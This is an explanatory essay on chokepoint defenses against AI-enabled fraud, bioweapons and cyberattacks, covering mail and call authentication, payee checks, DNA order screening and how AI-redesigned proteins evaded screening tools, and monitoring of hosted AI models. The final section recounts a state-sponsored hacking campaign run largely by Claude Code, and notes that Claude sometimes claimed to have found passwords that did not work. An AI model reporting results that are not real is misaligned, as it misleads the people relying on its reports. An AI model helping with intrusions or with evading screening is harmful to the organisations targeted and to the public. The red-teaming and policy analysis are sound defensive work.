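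*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that studies of embedded training contradict one another. In recent studies that found an improvement, most participants had not read the training material, so the fake phishing email may simply act as a reminder. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often receive training because they clicked on something risky, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained staff mixes up the effect of the training with existing differences between the groups.

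Even the better result would do little for a company where one click lets an intruder in. If 20 employees receive a phishing email and each independently has an 8.5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. At 4.2% each, it is 58%, but with 100 employees it is 99% even at that lower rate. Halving the rate would help much more against fraud on individuals, because each person who sees through the scam keeps their own money.

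*Phishing in Organizations* supports a different use of employees, which is to have them report suspicious emails. Their reports were an effective way to detect phishing and took little work to handle. A company that receives one report can remove the same email from every other inbox, so the most alert employee protects the rest. This makes reporting closer to Hirshleifer's best shot than to his weakest link.

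### Mail: one filter for everybody

Spam filters protect whole populations. Brundage and colleagues call them "a canonical example" of centralization helping defense. One reason is that Google can improve its filter with data from a huge number of users. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports Google's claim that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion emails a day. At that rate, up to 15 million a day would still get through. The count of blocked emails is probably more reliable than the percentage, because Google can't count unwanted emails that neither it nor the user recognises.

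Brundage and colleagues caution that centralizing a defense makes a compromise of the central system more harmful, and that attackers can study a central defense until they learn to evade it. For example, they can buy antivirus software and compare each update with the last to see what it detects. AI weakens mail filters in the same way it weakens filters that look for a worm's signature, because a language model can write every message differently.

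Sender authentication ignores the text and checks where the message came from. The original email protocols let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three later additions deal with this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature to each message.
- **DMARC** requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the one the reader sees, and lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

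All three had been available for over a decade, but each domain owner had to set them up, so adoption was as patchy as with other endpoint defenses. The big mail providers changed that by making delivery depend on authentication. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google announced stricter rules, starting in February 2024, for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo imposed similar ones. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, when a bulk sender's mail fails a check, Gmail temporarily slows it down and returns an error code that identifies the missing requirement.

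Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. They included more than half a million of the top ten million domains, or over 5%. Valimail sells authentication services, but its count fits the results Google published that October: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good practice. tech360.tv reports that the rules were implemented in April 2024, which would put enforcement about six months after the announcement.

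If the 75% and the 65% measure the same thing, only about 9% of the original unauthenticated mail was left. Still, a reduction of 265 billion messages over some nine months is only about a billion a day, while the filter blocks nearly 15 billion a day. Some of the reduction presumably came from legitimate but careless senders fixing their settings.

This was still fast compared with patching. A company that ignores a security update may never notice any harm, but one that ignored Gmail's rules would soon hear that its customers weren't getting their invoices. Google and Yahoo got millions of domain owners to act because they controlled email delivery to their users, which those owners needed every day.

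Authentication shows only that a message came from the domain it names. A criminal can pass by registering a look-alike domain for a few dollars and setting up its records correctly, or by breaking into a real employee's mailbox. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3. Criminals can also switch from email to an encrypted app such as WhatsApp, whose operator can't read messages to filter them but can suspend accounts that many people report.

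### Phone calls: signing the number

Callers can fake the number that caller ID shows, just as email senders can fake the "From" line. The US response is a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, has proposed tightening them and explains how they work in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The company that delivers the call verifies the signature with a public key and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

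The grade reflects how much the signing company knows about the caller. The figures below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products.

| Grade | What the signing company claims | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
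| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A robocall is an automated call, usually with a recorded message. An A-grade call is much less likely to be a robocall than a C-grade call, but A-grade calls are so much more common that they still make up about two-fifths of graded robocalls.

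Adoption has been slow. The FCC ordered phone companies to use the system on the internet-based (IP) parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, according to the Federal Register (2020). Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer got an extension until June 2023. The FCC later shortened that extension by a year for small companies without network equipment of their own, after finding that they were a likely source of illegal robocalls. In August 2026, more than five years after the main deadline, 54.8% of the calls that reached TransNexus' customers were signed, the highest share the company had recorded.

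The gaps are mostly among smaller carriers. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. STIR/SHAKEN works only on IP networks, and many smaller carriers still run older equipment. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that this equipment strips out the signature, so a signed call arrives unsigned if any network along the way uses it. In 2025, the FCC proposed giving these networks two years to upgrade or adopt a workaround.

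Robocallers have moved to where coverage is lowest. TNS says they hide their campaigns within smaller carriers. TransNexus suspects that some providers deliberately route calls over old equipment to remove their names from the calls (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, 2025).

Other providers don't hide, because they can give their customers an A. According to a filing cited by the FCC, 48% of illegal calls have an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Phone companies have poor incentives, because they earn money from the calls they grade.

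The companies that accept calls from other carriers may be a better control point. The call-tracing firm ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The FCC's database lists 10,872 providers. If the companies that accept calls from those 25 refused them, callers would need another route for most of this traffic. Companies have already had some chance to refuse such calls, but according to a consumer group, one provider's scam calls kept getting through even after repeated traces had identified it as the source. The FCC's proposal of May 2026 would require every company to vet the providers whose calls it accepts, but the rule would take effect no sooner than a year after its final version is published.

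Even full adoption of call signing would not detect cloned voices, because the signature covers the number and the company that signed, not the sound of the call. A scammer who legitimately rents a number and uses it to play a cloned voice can correctly receive an A-level attestation.

### Payments: a few banks behind most of the spam

A fraudster who gets past the mail and phone checks still has to collect the money. In a study published in 2011, researchers examined spam advertising drugs, replica watches and pirated software to find which part of the business had the fewest substitutes. They started from nearly a billion web addresses found in spam, visited the sites and sorted the relevant ones into 45 sales programmes. Then they placed orders and traced the card payments. The 76 payments for which they had transaction data went through 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over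 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

The other parts of the business were easier to replace. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting on demand. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days. They proposed that US credit card issuers refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Test purchases could be used to update the blacklist faster than the sellers could find another bank. US card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

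The study did not test the blacklist, but the team kept placing orders for four more months. Many sellers changed banks, nearly always to one the researchers had already identified, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers took this as evidence that few banks would accept the business. However, the three programmes that appear to have moved to the new bank accounted for about 59% of the spam volume in the study, so a blacklist that wasn't updated would soon have missed most of the spam.

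Scam victims often send the bank transfer themselves, so their bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. UK banks address part of this problem by checking the payee's name. When a customer sets up a transfer, the bank compares the name they entered with the name on the receiving account and warns them if the two don't match. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, which they did in 2020. It later extended the requirement to about 400 more firms, with a final deadline in October 2024. Until then, a fraudster could avoid the check by using an account at a firm that didn't offer it.

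According to figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, losses from transfers that victims had authorised rose 39%, from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, the first full year after the large banks had the check. By 2024 they had fallen 23%, to £451 million. Online habits during the pandemic and the rules on refunding victims also changed, among other things, so the totals can't show how much the check contributed.

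Checking the payee's name against the name on the account should work best when a fraudster poses as somebody the customer already knows, such as a builder who has supposedly changed banks, and the account is in another name. The check doesn't help if the fraudster gives the real account holder's name, and a victim who trusts the caller may dismiss the warning. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives the customer time to have doubts or talk to somebody else.

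### When the identity checks out

Sender authentication, call signing and payee checks compare a domain, a phone number or a name with a record, so a better-written email or a more lifelike voice doesn't affect the result. Better imitations are harder to catch for filters that scan text and for people who listen for something odd. AI companies can ban fraudsters' accounts, but that doesn't stop anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

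Such a check failed in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received robocalls with a deepfake of President Biden's voice and a false caller ID shortly before the state's primary. The phone company Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls and gave all of them an A. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied only on its customer's claim to be entitled to use the numbers. The signed calls went through the control point, so coverage was complete, but efficacy was zero. The signatures may have done harm, since an A makes a call look more trustworthy to the software that decides what to block. They did record which company had vouched for the calls, which helps investigators afterwards.

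Lingo could have prevented this by verifying the numbers. Other frauds pass every check without anyone making a mistake. A scammer who invents a person, befriends the victim online and recommends an investment doesn't need to impersonate anybody the victim knows, and can use their own domain, phone number and company account. In IC3's figures for 2025, investment and romance scams cost $9.5 billion, or 46% of all reported losses. Business email compromise, fake technical support and government impersonation, the categories that depend most on posing as a known organisation or person, cost $5.9 billion, or 28%. These categories are rough, since a fake investment site may copy a real broker, but they suggest that identity checks address the smaller part of the problem. Investment scams also account for 71% of the losses that the FBI linked to AI.

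Payments are a more promising control point for these scams than identity. A bank can see that a retired customer is sending her savings to an account opened last month, or that dozens of strangers have begun to pay into the same account, and it can delay the transfer or freeze the account without reading any messages. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency usually has to buy it first, so the bank that sends the money to the exchange may be the last one able to hold the payment.

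## Engineered pathogens: screening DNA orders, and what is left after a release

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence, much as a bank can stop a suspicious transfer while the money is still in the account. The design for a virus or toxin is only text until someone turns it into a molecule, and laboratories often buy their molecules from a supplier. Once a pathogen is spreading between people, refusing orders can no longer stop it. Protection then depends on vaccines, masks and clean indoor air, which have to be provided person by person and building by building.

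### What a supplier checks before it ships

DNA stores genetic instructions as a long sequence made up of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. A customer sends a synthesis company the sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and mails it in a vial. Companies also make RNA, a close relative, and laws refer to both as nucleic acids.

Suppliers can screen a DNA order by what is being ordered and who is ordering it, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a roadmap from a US think tank. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, both as nucleotides and as the protein they encode, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to disease or toxicity, the software flags the order and an employee reviews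 it. The company also verifies the customer's identity and institution and judges whether the stated purpose is plausible. It then ships, delays or refuses the order. US rules from 2024 also called for suppliers to keep records, report suspicious orders and protect their computers, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, which is supposed to confirm with high confidence that an order is harmless. In practice, screening can rule out only known sequences of concern and their close relatives.

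False alarms are the main running cost. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly flagged a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told KPBS in 2019 that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays more or less fixed, because a highly paid employee has to spend time on each near match. To use invented figures, if a company receives 200,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flag takes half an hour to clear, the company needs 1,000 hours of skilled work a year, possibly without receiving a single malicious order. A company that skips screening saves this money, while the public bears nearly all of the risk.

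The case for screening DNA orders is that AI affects the design of a pathogen much more than its production. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and turning a design into something that harms people still takes difficult laboratory work. A supplier can check an order without knowing which program designed the sequence, so screening also covers designs from open-weight models, whose developers cannot refuse a request.

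### AI-redesigned proteins and the screening software

Software that looks for resemblance has trouble detecting a protein that does the same job with a different sequence of amino acids. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft asked whether freely available AI tools for protein design could disguise dangerous proteins this way. The tools can change many of a protein's amino acids while keeping its shape and possibly its function. Microsoft called the work that followed the Paraphrase Project, because the process resembles rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

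*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025, reports a test of four screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The team generated more than 75,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, a count given in heise online's *Study*, and ran them through the tools. The team included two suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and developers of screening software.

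Some tools missed many variants, and for certain proteins, every variant got past at least one tool. The developers then updated their software. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools flagged, on average, 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to work like the natural protein.

The 97% detection rate covers only the variants predicted most likely to work, not all 75,000. Leaving out the rest is sensible because a broken toxin is harmless, but the choice relies on computer predictions, and the team did not make or test any of the proteins. If many of the "likely" variants would fail, the original gap was less dangerous than it looked. If the predictions wrongly dismissed some variants that would work, the true detection rate could be lower than 97%. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven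 protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, a follow-up preprint, argues for testing such predictions in the laboratory with harmless stand-ins.

A 3% miss rate is less of a problem for a DNA supplier than for a firewall, because each order costs money, takes days and comes with a name, a delivery address and a payment, whereas an attacker can send a firewall thousands of variations for almost nothing. On these figures, somebody with a working design has a 97% chance of being flagged on the first order. As in Lohn's model of attackers who adapt, each failed attempt risks discovery. This advantage exists only if suppliers report flagged orders and somebody follows up.

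The software has performed reasonably well since. The same group gave the four updated tools a harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade. All four still work by comparing an order with something known. Scientists who commented on the paper for the Science Media Centre considered it a larger challenge to predict which entirely new proteins would be harmful.

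### Ten months instead of three days

Microsoft's first internal report on the flaw is dated 27 October 2023. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team took ten months to develop an update and distribute it to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. The paper came out on 2 October 2025, after the fixes had shipped and 23 months after the internal report.

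The DNA update took about 100 times as long as Cloudflare's rule against React2Shell, which was running three days after the first report. Both were chokepoint defenses and depended on a small group working in secret before publication. Several differences probably explain the gap.

One is that nobody had done this before. Vercel could rely on existing contacts at companies that had handled many urgent flaws, while Horvitz's team had to find the right people, agree on how to share dangerous information and adapt emergency-response methods from cybersecurity. The team met regularly for months.

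Testing was also much harder. Engineers can run an attack on a copy of a vulnerable website and see at once whether a new rule stops it. The team working on proteins had to generate the variants, estimate which would work, and then see what each tool missed. It also had to make sure that better detection did not give suppliers too many false alarms.

A firewall network is one system run by one company, whereas the four screening tools had different developers and methods. Each tool needed its own update, and then each supplier had to run the new version. At that stage the suppliers are endpoints, like website owners with a patch to install. According to the Hindustan Times article, somebody also has to pay for repeated updates, check that they work and ensure that suppliers use them.

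The delay appears to have done no harm, since nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The next update could be much quicker because the contacts and test methods now exist. It would be quicker still if suppliers sent their orders to a shared screening service, where one change would protect them all at once.

### Orders that nobody screens

The update helps only if a supplier screens its orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by mail order, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Many large companies have since adopted screening voluntarily. But in 2023 MIT researchers sent 38 suppliers test orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 shipped them. The researchers had designed the orders to be hard to catch, and the test predates the Paraphrase update, so it shows performance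 against a skilled adversary rather than the usual quality of screening. The result is still bad, because screening is meant to stop skilled adversaries.

Nobody publishes the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says only that not every supplier screens and that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

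If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of companies would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would therefore have a 72% chance of being stopped. A buyer who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them, and the defense then protects almost nobody. This is presumably the reason for another of the 2030 targets, which Joshua and colleagues call "strategic ambiguity": policies and disclosures should not let a malicious buyer work out which suppliers might let an order through. This target conflicts with the openness that helps in other fields. Vercel could publish the number of ways past its firewall because it had closed them, but a public ranking of weak DNA suppliers would show malicious buyers where to order.

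Benchtop synthesizers make short pieces of DNA inside a laboratory, so there is no order for a company to check. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that some companies already sell equipment that can turn an AI-generated design directly into a protein. The control point then moves to the manufacturer, which can check who buys new machines and build screening into them. A machine already in a laboratory is an endpoint, like an old router, and its owner has to agree to replace it.

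Screening also covers only one route to a pathogen. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Laboratories that store dangerous organisms need their own controls, and DNA suppliers can't help with those.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The US has moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, which showed what gene synthesis could do, and that private groups had written screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. The US health department then issued guidance. The version described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends screening sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and also covers benchtop synthesis machines.

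In April 2024 the White House made screening DNA orders a condition of federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. Suppliers then had to consider both the old framework and whatever would follow it. A stricter standard under the old framework was due on 13 October 2026. It would have required suppliers to identify dangerous sequences by their function as well as by their resemblance to known ones. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November.

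NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, dated 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

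The policy replaces suppliers' own assurances with outside checks. NIST will test screeners and suppliers, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need only check the list, which should make compliance easy. After a 340-day phase-in, the policy will apply in full from October 2027, about three and a half years after the 2024 framework and 21 years after the *Guardian* bought its piece of smallpox DNA.

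| Buyer in the US | Ordering DNA from a supplier | Buying a new benchtop machine | Using a machine bought earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory with federal life sciences funding | Supplier must screen, from October 2027 at the latest | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs | No requirement; trade-ins encouraged |
| Private company, laboratory or individual | Supplier may choose to screen | Manufacturer may choose to build screening in | No requirement |

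The second row is the weak part. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that suppliers with both kinds of customers may end up screening everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Somebody planning an attack is also unlikely to have federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, quotes experts who welcomed the policy anyway. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whose group had run the 2023 test, hoped that suppliers would extend screening to all customers.

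Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier that sells in the US, and NTI wants them merged into one law early in 2027. The industry is largely in favour. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of US companies that make DNA. The proposal suits both groups, which doesn't make it wrong. Suppliers that already screen would no longer be undercut by competitors that skip the work, and the cost would fall mainly on the DNA industry rather than on AI companies.

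Europe has no comparable duty in force yet. The European Commission put gene synthesis screening into its biotechnology bill, according to the US advocacy group ARI (2026), but the Parliament and the member states must adopt the bill before it becomes binding. The UK published guidance in 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are now considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws. As in the US, a buyer could get around any British rules by ordering from a country with looser ones.

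*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the US could use its market to get some foreign DNA suppliers to screen orders, since those that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Gmail's rules for bulk senders worked this way, but nearly every business needs to reach Gmail users, while a small DNA supplier with local customers may not need American ones.

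### After a release: from a vaccine to doses in arms

If screening fails, or if the pathogen comes from another source, defense depends on the response after release. Whatever its origin, COVID-19 is the best available measure of how fast vaccines can follow a new virus. Nearly every government treated it as an emergency.

| Event | Date | Days after the genome became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
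| Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus becomes public | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles on the design of its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives it in a trial | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| UK authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half of the world's people have had at least one dose | Early November 2021 | About 660 |
| A quarter of people in low-income countries have had one | Late 2022 | About 1,050 |

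Designing the vaccine was a best shot in Hirshleifer's sense, and it took two days. Most of the next 324 days went on trials and on building up production. Vaccination then depended on the sum of billions of separate injections, and reaching half the world's people after authorisation took about as long as all the earlier steps together. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses. By the end of 2021, about 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had.

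The date of the first dose also overstates how quickly vaccines protected people. Protection takes a couple of weeks to build, and most vaccines needed a second dose. Later variants infected many vaccinated people, although the vaccines continued to prevent most severe illness. Vaccines still prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year, according to modelling by Imperial College London.

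Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would have saved 226 days in 2020. If the rollout then took as long as it did last time, half the world would have a first dose after about 14 months instead of 22. Meeting the goal would therefore remove only about a third of the delay. Cutting the rest would require more factories in more countries, and people ready to give the injections, before an outbreak begins.

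COVID-19 was also a favourable case, because researchers already knew from years of work on the related diseases SARS and MERS which part of the virus a vaccine should target. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades. A new engineered pathogen could fall anywhere between these two cases, so a plan that relies on a vaccine in 100 days also needs other protection that can last if the vaccine takes 1,000.

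### Masks, and why an epidemic rewards partial protection

Masks are available on the first day if somebody has stockpiled them. A government can buy and distribute them centrally, but they are still an endpoint defense because each person has to wear one properly every day.

Contagion adds something that the patching formulas lack, because a person who doesn't get infected doesn't infect others. As with worms, an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and a mask halves both what its wearer breathes out and what its wearer breathes in (invented figures). If a share c of people wear one, and wearers and non-wearers mix at random, then

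people infected by each case = 3 × (1 − 0.5c)².

With 40% of people wearing masks, each case infects 1.9 others, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. At 80%, each case infects 1.08 others, and at about 85% the number falls below one, so the outbreak shrinks. The last few percent matter a great deal here, unlike in summed defenses such as patching separate websites. Few countries kept mask-wearing near 85% for long, and many infections happen at home, where people rarely wear masks.

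Cleaner indoor air reduces the share of people who would have to wear masks. If ventilation and filters cut transmission by 30% everywhere, that share would fall from 85% to about 62%. Filters also keep working when people are tired of masks, but it would be difficult to achieve that cut everywhere.

### Drinking water has a treatment plant, and air does not

Cities solved a similar problem for drinking water more than a century ago. In 1908 the company supplying Jersey City became the first in the US to chlorinate a city's water continuously, after building the equipment in a little over three months. Every household on the pipes got cleaner water at once, without buying anything or knowing about it. Within about a decade, hundreds of other American cities had followed. Deaths from typhoid fell sharply over those years, though economists still disagree about how much of the wider fall in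 mortality came from water treatment.

The treatment plant works as a control point because nearly all the water has to pass through it. Jersey City could add chlorine within months because it had already done the slow, expensive work of building a reservoir and a network of pipes to every home. About two billion people still lack safely managed drinking water at home, mostly because they have no such network or can't rely on it. A chokepoint defense can be deployed quickly only where the infrastructure it depends on already exists.

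Indoor air has to be cleaned building by building, because a city has no central air supply. The air in each room is a mix of outdoor air and the breath of the people inside. An owner who installs filters pays for them, but the benefits go mostly to visitors, employees and pupils. Varian's analysis predicts underinvestment in such cases, and most offices and schools do have air systems designed more for temperature and smell than for infection.

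Some smaller control points exist. An airline controls the air in all its cabins, and a school district can fit filters in hundreds of classrooms. In a building with central ventilation, one better filter in the main system serves every room. Building codes cover more buildings, because one rule applies to all new construction in a state or country. But like the European rules for cameras, codes mainly affect what is built from now on, and buildings last much longer than cameras. If 2% of floor space is new or fully refurbished each year (an invented but plausible figure), a new code reaches about 18% of it in ten years. Portable air cleaners can be in place within days, if enough of them exist, and governments could stockpile them as they do masks.

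Gaps in coverage also weaken air cleaning more than water treatment. A house with its own well doesn't make its neighbours' treated water unsafe, but someone infected in an unventilated bar carries the infection into a well-ventilated office the next morning. Cleaner air in some buildings still slows an outbreak, as the mask formula shows for people, but it doesn't give anyone the near-complete protection that a good treatment plant gives everyone connected to it.

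### Sampling sewage and travellers to start earlier

Sewers carry a whole district's waste to one plant, which centralizes detection somewhat as water pipes centralize treatment. A laboratory can look for a pathogen in a few samples without anyone seeing a doctor or agreeing to a test. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis. Health officials then offered boosters to all children in the city aged one to nine. Detection took a few people at a treatment works, but the response needed hundreds of thousands of parents to bring a child to a clinic.

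Airports are another chokepoint. From September 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected nasal swabs from arriving international passengers who volunteered, and tested them in batches. The programme detected the BA.3 variant of Omicron 43 days before anyone else in the US reported it, and BA.2 seven days before. Those are good results for a programme at four airports, but BA.3 never became common, so the 43 days made no practical difference. The volunteers were also a small share of all arrivals.

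The value of a warning depends on how fast the infection is growing. COVID-19 infections doubled roughly every three days in many places in early 2020. At that rate, an alarm one week earlier comes when there are about a fifth as many infections. Suppose sewage testing can detect an outbreak once 1,000 people in a city are infected, while doctors would notice it at 10,000 (invented figures again). Sewage testing then has a lead of about ten days, but sampling and laboratory work use up part of it. With weekly samples, the average wait for the next one is 3.5 days, and if the laboratory then needs five days, only a day and a half remains. With daily samples and a two-day turnaround, about seven and a half days remain. Weekly sampling is fine for following a seasonal disease, but it loses most of the lead on a new, fast-spreading one.

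Engineered pathogens are harder to detect in sewage because most tests look for specific, known pathogens. Finding an unknown one means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and searching for sequences that look suspicious or are rapidly becoming more common. This costs more and is less sensitive, since the pathogen makes up a tiny fraction of the sample. The software also has to recognise a threat that may resemble nothing in its database, and DNA order screening has the same weakness.

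A week's warning is short compared with the 326 days it took to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine, so most of its value lies in slowing the spread while there are still few cases. If infections kept doubling every three days, those starting from one case would exceed the world's population within 100 days, and no vaccine could arrive in time. If masks, cleaner air and isolating the sick stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow about tenfold during a 100-day wait for a vaccine and nearly 1,900-fold during a 326-day wait, unless the pathogen began to run out of people to infect.

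## AI companies as the control point, and open-weight models

A company that runs an AI model may see a dangerous project when someone asks the model for help, before a DNA supplier receives an order. The developers of the strongest models keep the parameters private and run them on their own servers or a cloud partner's. Every user's requests therefore pass through machines they control, and one change there applies to all users. Once a developer publishes a capable model's parameters, however, anyone can run a copy that no company monitors.

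### What a hosting company can change

The company can choose who gets the model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. It can monitor an account over weeks, which may reveal a pattern that no single message would. It can also close the account or withdraw the model.

Anthropic combines access limits with refusals by offering the same model under two names. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced for the general public on 9 June 2026, blocks some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and passes them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 blocks fewer requests, and only vetted organisations could use it.

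An AI company can withdraw a model within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by disabling Fable 5 and a second model for every customer, and announced this the same day. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Most software vendors can't withdraw a faulty program that people have already installed.

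Attackers can evade safeguards on hosted models, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent this completely. It therefore relies on monitoring to catch what gets through, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate.

### Ten days from detection to bans

The best-documented shutdown of a malicious campaign is one that Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it worked out the campaign's size, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

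Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions in each intrusion.

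Ten days is shorter than the 43-day median for patching, but far longer than the 29 minutes that intruders take on average, according to CrowdStrike, to move from the first computer to another. The exposure window was also longer than ten days, because the campaign began before Anthropic noticed it. Outsiders can't calculate how much longer, because Anthropic didn't give the date of the first malicious request.

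Anthropic could see only part of what happened. It had the text of the conversations, but the text doesn't prove whether a user has permission, because a consultant testing a client's network and a thief can send the same requests. Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only the use of Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group also used other models or switched to one after the ban. The record of the break-ins was also unreliable, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. After Anthropic closed the accounts, each victim still had to remove the group from its network and change its passwords.

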